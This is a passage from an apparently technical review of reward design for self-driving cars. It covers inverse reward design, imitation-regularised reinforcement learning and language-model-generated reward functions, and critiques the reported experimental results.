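Here $\tilde{w}$ are the written weights and $\tilde{\phi}$ are the average features of the driving they produce in the test town. $P(w)$ is the probability of the true weights $w$ before anyone sees the written ones, and $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential for the other rewards the designer could have written. Weights $w$ are therefore more probable if, judged by $w$, the written reward produced good driving compared with those other rewards. Since no drive in the test town passes a cyclist, weights of 0, −10 and −50 remain as probable as before.

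The car can then choose the path with the best worst case. If squeezing past a cyclist saves time worth 1 point, the total reward for doing so might be anywhere from −49 to 1. Waiting earns 0, so the car waits because 0 is better than −49.

Planning for the worst case requires a decision about what counts as zero. Adding a constant to every return doesn't affect ordinary planning, but it can change the choice here, because uncertainty about a weight doesn't lower the worst-case return of an option whose features are all zero. If the starting state counts as zero, the car tends to stay where it is when the weights are uncertain. If typical driving from the tests counts as zero, it tends to drive as it did there. The second choice worked best in the experiments, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

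They tested the method on a grid where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the written reward did not mention. A robot that took the reward literally often went through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the known types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. Inference became harder for the robot using inverse reward design, because the written reward now applied to the classifier's output and was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

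A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss unfamiliar things that are good, so a car might refuse to use a newly opened bypass. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are independent, that the reward is a weighted sum, and that the features can express the true goal. It could detect uncertainty in the weight given to cyclists, for example, but only if some measurement distinguishes cyclists from lamp posts.

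### Asking the designer about the right roads

Uncertainty about the weights can also be used to choose which road to test next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies this to a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane past traffic cones and cars travelling at constant speed. The reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, lane position, distance from cars, distance from obstacles and staying inside the road's edges.

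The program keeps a large set of candidates for the true reward. It looks for a road layout on which the candidates differ in the most informative way and shows it to the designer, who writes a reward that works there. The designer's reward makes some candidates less likely, and the program then chooses another layout. The designer can write a reward for the new layout alone, which earlier research found easier than writing one that suits every layout.

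He and Dragan compared their method with choosing layouts at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. In tests with simulated designers, it found better rewards than either. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to write rewards over four rounds. On roads the experts had not seen, the rewards written with the method produced, on average, the fewest violations, such as collisions, leaving the road or stopping.

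Crowded roads were poor tests because they kept exposing the same problems, which earlier versions of the reward had often already fixed. The car once crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Some of the most useful layouts led to near misses that the experts rated among the worst behaviour. These broke none of the seven rules in the evaluation, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

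This is still trial and error, but the trials are better chosen. It might have helped the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study, some of whom probably never saw the layout on which their reward failed. But the program has to work out how the car would drive under every possible reward on every candidate layout. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 planning problems per round. This was feasible for a simple car with a fast planner, but He and Dragan call running reinforcement learning for each problem intractable. They suggest learning a fast planner instead. A policy that takes its reward weights as an input, like Gigaflow's, might serve as that planner, at least within the range of weights it was trained on.

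### Imitation with a correcting reward

A policy can also learn to copy human driving directly, without a reward. It drives well in situations covered by the recordings it learned from, but small errors take it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors. It may also learn the wrong cause for an action. If people in the recordings brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, the policy may react to the lights and ignore the obstacle that made the other driver brake.

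Reinforcement learning can correct such mistakes, and imitation then supplies part of the guidance that the reward would otherwise have to provide. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe earlier hybrids, such as Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough*, that start with imitation and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning, or alternate between the two.

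*SPACeR* keeps the human influence throughout training. Its policies learn by self-play to control the surrounding traffic in a simulator. A larger model trained on recorded driving serves as the reference, and gives a probability for each action that a human might take. The task reward has a bonus for reaching a goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The researchers tested two ways to add the human influence:

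- a likelihood reward, the logarithm of the reference probability of the action taken
- a divergence penalty, which measures how far the policy's whole set of probabilities is from the reference's

The likelihood reward and the divergence penalty favour different behaviour. Suppose human drivers yield at a certain kind of junction 90% of the time. Under the likelihood reward, a policy that always yields gets ln 0.9, or −0.11, per decision. One that yields 90% of the time averages −0.33, so matching people exactly scores lower. Under the divergence penalty, the policy that matches people has no penalty, and the one that always yields has a penalty of 0.11.

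The table gives results for 8-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. The realism score measures how closely features such as speed, distances to other road users and position on the map match human driving. The distance in the table is between the recorded drive and the closest of several simulated ones.

| Training signal | Realism | Distance from recorded drive |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
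| Goal and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal and divergence penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Penalties for infractions and divergence | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same with likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The divergence penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement. It also made the goal bonus unnecessary, which is useful because the bonus had encouraged cars to accelerate unnaturally. The reward no longer needed any term for progress, lane position or comfort. The designers still had to choose the two infraction penalties and the weight of the divergence penalty.

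The reference model doesn't have to be very good, since a policy trained with one that scored only 0.64 for realism still reached 0.73. But the realism score has faults. In one scene, the simulated car lost points for driving straight on, though it stayed on the road, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Where sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, policies that repeat the crash score higher. And a policy that drives realistically in simulated traffic is not necessarily a good driver for a passenger, since real traffic includes careless people.

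### What still has to be weighed

Noguchi and Yamamoto at Toyota trained a policy that drives from camera images. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed collection of drives, in this case simulated ones. This avoided repeated training in a photorealistic simulator, where testing each change to the reward takes a lot of computation. The drives came from imperfect controllers with random errors added, so they included many crashes.

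Copying such driving would be a bad idea. For each moment, the researchers therefore constructed a pseudo-expert path from the original human recording. They took the two recorded positions nearest to the car, blended the paths that the human driver followed from them, and chose the most similar of 4,096 standard paths. The reward is

$$r = -0.1\,D + r_{\text{event}}$$

where $D$ is the mean squared distance between the path taken and the pseudo-expert path, and $r_{\text{event}}$ is −10 for a collision, for leaving the road or for leaving the route. A separate term in the training objective, with its own weight, also pulls the policy towards the pseudo-expert path.

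In 20 dangerous scenes, where another vehicle cut in or blocked the way, the policy collided in 29.9% of runs, compared with 38.2% for the same network trained only to imitate the pseudo-expert paths. In ordinary scenes, the share of the route completed rose from 31.8% to 52.8%, but the policy still crashed in about half of them. It also drove less smoothly than most of the pure imitators. Noguchi and Yamamoto expected this because the reward has no term for jerk.

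They then varied the reward, with the separate imitation term at twice the weight used in the main result.

| Imitation weight in the reward | Penalty for a crash or leaving the road or route | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 34.5% | 37.2% |

The penalty had to be neither too low nor too high, as with rewards that use no human data. Noguchi and Yamamoto say that a penalty of 20 made the car too conservative. That would explain the shorter routes, but caution alone should not have made the car collide more often than it did with a penalty of 10. The extra collisions more likely came from poorer learning under the larger penalty, or from chance.

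The separate imitation term needed tuning too. Without it, the car collided in 87.3% of the dangerous scenes. With the term weighted ten times as heavily as in the main result, the car collided in 48.8%.

The choice of training drives mattered even more than the penalty. When the researchers replaced some of the drives with random driving and kept the reward the same, route completion rose from 46.5% to 72.0%, but collisions in the dangerous scenes rose from 28.1% to 74.7%. Their explanation is that going straight looks excellent next to random swerving, so the policy learned to keep going even when it should have stopped. They found the best mixture of drives by trying several.

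## Can a language model write the reward?

A large language model can do much of the trial and error in reward design by writing the reward as program code and proposing changes to it. A designer can read and check the resulting formula. Researchers also use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to reward the car directly at each step, but this approach produces no such formula.

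### The loop

Eureka, a 2023 system for robotics tasks, set the pattern for much of the work on written rewards. One round of such a loop goes as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the variables that the simulator provides, such as the car's speed and whether it has crashed.
2. It writes several reward functions as program code.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each one.
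4. A score, which researchers call the fitness metric, ranks the trained agents.
5. The model receives the best reward function and its training results, and writes new versions.

Eureka trained agents on many candidate rewards in parallel, which would be a lot of work for a person. But it needs a fitness metric, as *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out, and writing one may be no easier than writing the reward. Other systems, such as Text2Reward, use a person's comments on each agent instead.

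The basic prompt has changed little since. *RF-Agent* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026) both begin by telling the model, "You are a reward engineer trying to write reward functions". *RF-Agent* searches by arranging its attempts as a tree, while *MLREF* reuses parts of earlier rewards. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short stages, because a reward written for a whole task tends to be complicated and often requires human feedback or a long search.

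### Highway driving in 2024

In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to Highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane traffic. They gave the model the simulator's source code without its reward function and asked it to write one for a car that drives fast, avoids collisions and keeps right. They began with GPT-4 and switched to Claude 3 Haiku, which worked better and cost less.

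The model's first rewards did worse than the simulator's own, which experts had written. After five rounds they did better, with a success rate 22% higher on average across three traffic settings. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' reward, so they should have favoured it. But success meant only that the car did not collide within 40 decisions. The success rate did not measure speed, which was part of the task, so a reward that only made the car slower could have scored higher.

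One revision in the paper shows what the model changed. The earlier version took the lowest of three terms, for collisions, speed and lane. The later one adds them up:

$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{collision}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{speed}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{lane}}$$

The model also doubled a parameter in the collision term from 5 to 10, which has almost no effect. The term is 1 without a crash, and the change lowers its value in a crash from $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, to $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. The new formula matters more, because a car that crashes at a good speed in the right-hand lane still earns 0.4 for that step, whereas any crash reduced the reward to zero in the earlier version.

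Because the reward is ordinary code, a designer can compare returns on paper. Over 40 steps, perfect driving earns 40, and a crash halfway earns about 20 if it ends the episode. A car that stood still in the right-hand lane would earn 0.8 per step for keeping right and not crashing, or 32 in all. The reward therefore ranks the crash last, as it should, but driving matches standing still at only

$$N = \frac{32 - 20}{40 - 32} = 1.5$$

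safe trips per crash.

### Racing against GT Sophy

GT Sophy is a reinforcement-learning driver that beat top human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Game designers and experts in reinforcement learning took a long time to develop its current reward. Two of the eight terms reward progress along the track and gaining places. The other six penalise leaving the track, hitting walls, any contact with another car, collisions that GT Sophy causes, abrupt steering and frequent changes of steering direction. The penalty for causing a collision grows with the square of the difference in velocity between the cars.

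Ma and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, tried to match this driver from one deliberately vague sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model saw only the names and types of the variables in the game's code, with comments, which the researchers had tidied up beforehand.

In each round, GPT-4o describes the reward terms in words, then writes ten reward functions and chooses their weights. A program runs each function on random inputs and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. A filter keeps five of the ten, and an agent trains on each for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training time.

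GPT-4.1 then replaces the fitness metric. It compares the five agents in pairs, using the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. It receives the video in 15-second clips, along with the game's data for every frame, and describes how the two agents differ. A language model reads all the descriptions for a pair and picks the better agent of the pair. The logistic formula for preferences turns the ten verdicts into a ranking. A researcher then watches the winner and writes a comment. GPT-4o receives the comment, the winning code and a record of what each reward term contributed during training.

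After four rounds, new agents train on the final reward for the full time. Ma and colleagues ran the full procedure and two reduced versions ten times each. They tested each agent in four-lap races, starting it last against 19 cars controlled by the game. A run counted as valid if the agent spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid runs | Better average place than GT Sophy | Average distance to the leader, best run |
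|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The researcher's comments mattered more than the wider search. Removing the search left eight valid runs, while removing the comments left only three. The difference between three runs beating GT Sophy and one doing so is small enough to be chance.

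GPT-4.1 was a fairly good judge. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 79%. But it relied heavily on the game's data. Given only the video, which was all the people had, it agreed with them on 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

The filter probably contributed little. It uses Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score to check each new reward against the verdicts collected so far. Ma and colleagues found that this score reliably predicts which agent is better only after about 100 verdicts, but a run collects just 40.

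The search also takes a lot of computing, though the person writes only a few comments and no code. GT Sophy trains for about ten days on one A100 chip and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, each short training run takes two days, so the 20 runs in one search take 40 days on the same equipment, or eight days on five sets of it. The final training adds another ten days.

The same procedure produced a car that races in reverse and one that drifts through corners. One search was enough for each, with the results judged by eye.

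### Familiar terms and guessed weights

The generated rewards are much like those that people write. Ma and colleagues sorted the terms in 200 of them. All 200 dealt with collisions, leaving the track and progress, 91% dealt with smoothness, and 55% rewarded the car for staying near the centre line. The centre-line term kept the cars in the earlier racing game from cutting corners, and the model presumably learned it from the many published rewards that contain it.

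The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. By adjusting only the weights, Ma and colleagues could make nearly every generated reward agree almost perfectly with the best one on a set of recorded races. GPT-4o supplied the terms, which designers already know how to list, but it guessed the weights while writing the code, with no separate step for tuning them.

Ma and colleagues then took two rewards from poor runs, adjusted their weights to match the best reward and trained a new agent on each. One agent improved. The other finished higher than before but collided more than agents trained on the best reward, although its reward agreed almost perfectly with the best one on the recordings. Small differences between rewards can therefore still matter in situations that only the new agent gets into.

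### Several models and a training plan

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, divide the work in CARLA among several instances of GPT-4o. One plans each stage of training. Others analyse and write the reward and choose a curriculum, a sequence of practice traffic that usually goes from easy to hard. Five policies train in parallel, each with its own reward and curriculum. At the end of a stage, another instance scores video clips of the five policies, and a last one uses these scores and the test statistics to pick the winner. If a proposed reward needs a variable that the code doesn't provide, a person decides whether to add it.

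The Gran Turismo study trains a new agent for each candidate reward. Here, the winning policy from each stage continues training under a new reward in the next, for five stages of 1,000 episodes each. In the first stage, on a nearly empty road, the model recommended 80 to 100 points for arriving and 0.01 to 0.05 per step for progress, and treated collisions as a minor concern. This resembles annealing, except that in annealing the designer fixes the true penalty beforehand, while here the model chooses the next reward at each stage. No single reward therefore defines what the finished policy was trained to do.

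The table gives the share of 100 trials in dense traffic in which the car overtook and arrived in time without a collision.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 62% |
| Expert's reward and curriculum | 77% |
| AutoReward, first attempt | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five rounds | 70% |
| LearningFlow: language models write reward and curriculum | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues, without the planner | 89% |
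| Peng and colleagues, complete | 93% |

AutoReward is a later system by Han's team. As in their earlier result, the first attempt does worse than the expert's reward and the fifth revision does better. However, with 100 trials each, the 8-point lead has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Adding a curriculum to the expert's reward gained 15 points, so the order of practice, rather than the reward, may account for much of the lead in the bottom rows.

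Peng and colleagues also tested their policies on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. A person drove a second robot, and a motion-capture system supplied both robots' positions. The first robot overtook, merged and crossed junctions successfully. These runs show that the policies' decisions carry over from simulation to a physical machine, but there were too few to estimate a collision rate.

### A reward from images and sentences

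DriveMind, by Wasif and colleagues, gives a reward at each step without writing any code. It uses a version of CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description end up close together. At every step, the system compares a view of the road from above with two sentences. One describes a danger, such as "the car is about to crash", and the other the ideal, such as "no collisions occur". The reward is

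$$r_{\text{language}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u_{\text{ideal}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u_{\text{danger}})$$

where $v$ stands for the image, $u$ for a sentence, and the cosine measures how similar they are. If the image has a similarity of 0.3 to the ideal and 0.2 to the danger, the reward is 0.05.

Fixed sentences don't suit every scene, so when a view differs enough from recent ones, a second, smaller model writes a new pair, such as "Close tailgater risks rear-end crash" and "Slow gently and maintain safe gap". This takes about 3 seconds and happens roughly once in 100 steps. Doing it at all million training steps would take 34 days, compared with 56 hours for the whole training run. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) deals with the same delay by calculating rewards separately, so the car can keep driving meanwhile.

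The language reward is only one part of the total:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \rho_1 \,(\text{speed} \times \text{centring} \times \text{heading} \times \text{stability}) + \rho_2\, r_{\text{language}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{foresight}}$$

The foresight term compares a prediction of the next view with the ideal sentence. The four factors in brackets are conventional measurements between 0 and 1, as in many hand-written rewards. Wasif and colleagues call the product of these factors a strict safety veto, because a single factor of zero makes it zero. But the other terms are added to the product, so the total can still be positive. They also say that $\rho_1$ should be much larger than $\rho_2$, yet they set both to 1, with $\lambda$ at 0.05. The designer still chooses the weights, and Wasif and colleagues list tuning them automatically as future work.

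Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Version | Average speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.4 km/h | 97% |
| Without foresight | 19.2 km/h | 87% |
| Without the language reward | 17.6 km/h | 67% |
| Without the four measurements | 0.6 km/h | 0% |

The language reward helps, but without the hand-written part the car hardly moves. Among the rival rewards that Wasif and colleagues trained, four that relied on comparing images with text also had a success rate of zero. The best hand-written reward reached 73%. Revolve, in which a language model writes the reward code, reached 83% with human judgements and 63% without them. These differences are uncertain, because each reward had three training runs and the 83% has a standard deviation of 24 points. The results also come from the town in which the cars had trained.

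To test the reward on real scenes, Wasif and colleagues converted 10,000 dash-cam images into views from above. The language reward averaged 0.118 on these images, close to the 0.130 in the simulator. But nobody drove a car in this test, and similar averages don't show that better driving gets a higher reward. A designer also can't check this by adding up the rewards for an imagined drive, because the model computes each reward from an actual image.

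### Will the reward work with another algorithm?

A language model's search is also likely to produce reward overfitting, because the loop keeps whichever reward did best with one algorithm and its settings. Testing more candidates increases the risk. Suppose five candidates are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 14 points, as Roach's did between training runs. The candidate with the highest score will, on average, look 16 points better than it is, and the model will base its next revision on that candidate.

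None of these driving studies trained one algorithm on a reward that a language model had written for another. Peng and colleagues came closest when they replaced PPO with DQN and SAC, two other common algorithms, and still had success rates of 86% and 85% in dense traffic. But they ran the whole loop with each algorithm, so the language model could fit the rewards to it. Training DQN on the rewards written for PPO would have directly tested whether a reward written for one algorithm works for another.

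The Gran Turismo study provides some evidence that rewards can still work when agents train for longer than they did in the search. The search picked its winners after short training that reused the previous winner's experience. The final agents trained from scratch for five times as long, and all ten runs were still valid. However, the study used GT Sophy's algorithm and settings throughout.

### The score that picks the winner

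Unlike ordinary tuning, a search with an explicit fitness metric keeps the statement of the problem separate from the reward used for learning, as Booth and colleagues recommend. The search uses the metric only to score finished drives, so the metric can be sparse, include a firm limit on collisions or put a dollar value on deaths without making the policy harder to train.

Somebody still has to write that score, and the scores in use are crude. Han and colleagues count any 40 decisions without a collision as a success. Peng and colleagues require the car to arrive in time without a collision, so a car that cuts in front of another driver scores as well as one that waits for a gap. The final Gran Turismo test limits contact and leaving the track. Those limits come from the record of GT Sophy, an earlier agent that experts had shaped by hand, and a road car has no such predecessor to take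 limits from.

Asking a vision-language model to compare drives replaces the reward formula, but safety still has to be weighed against delay. A request for "safe and efficient" driving doesn't specify how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a near miss, so the model's comparisons determine that trade-off.

Even a good score can miss rare failures if it is computed from too few trips. A car that crashes on one trip in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 test trips without a crash. A search that tests each candidate reward on 100 trips therefore often can't distinguish that car from one that crashes once in 10,000 trips, and then has no basis for choosing between the collision penalties that produced them.
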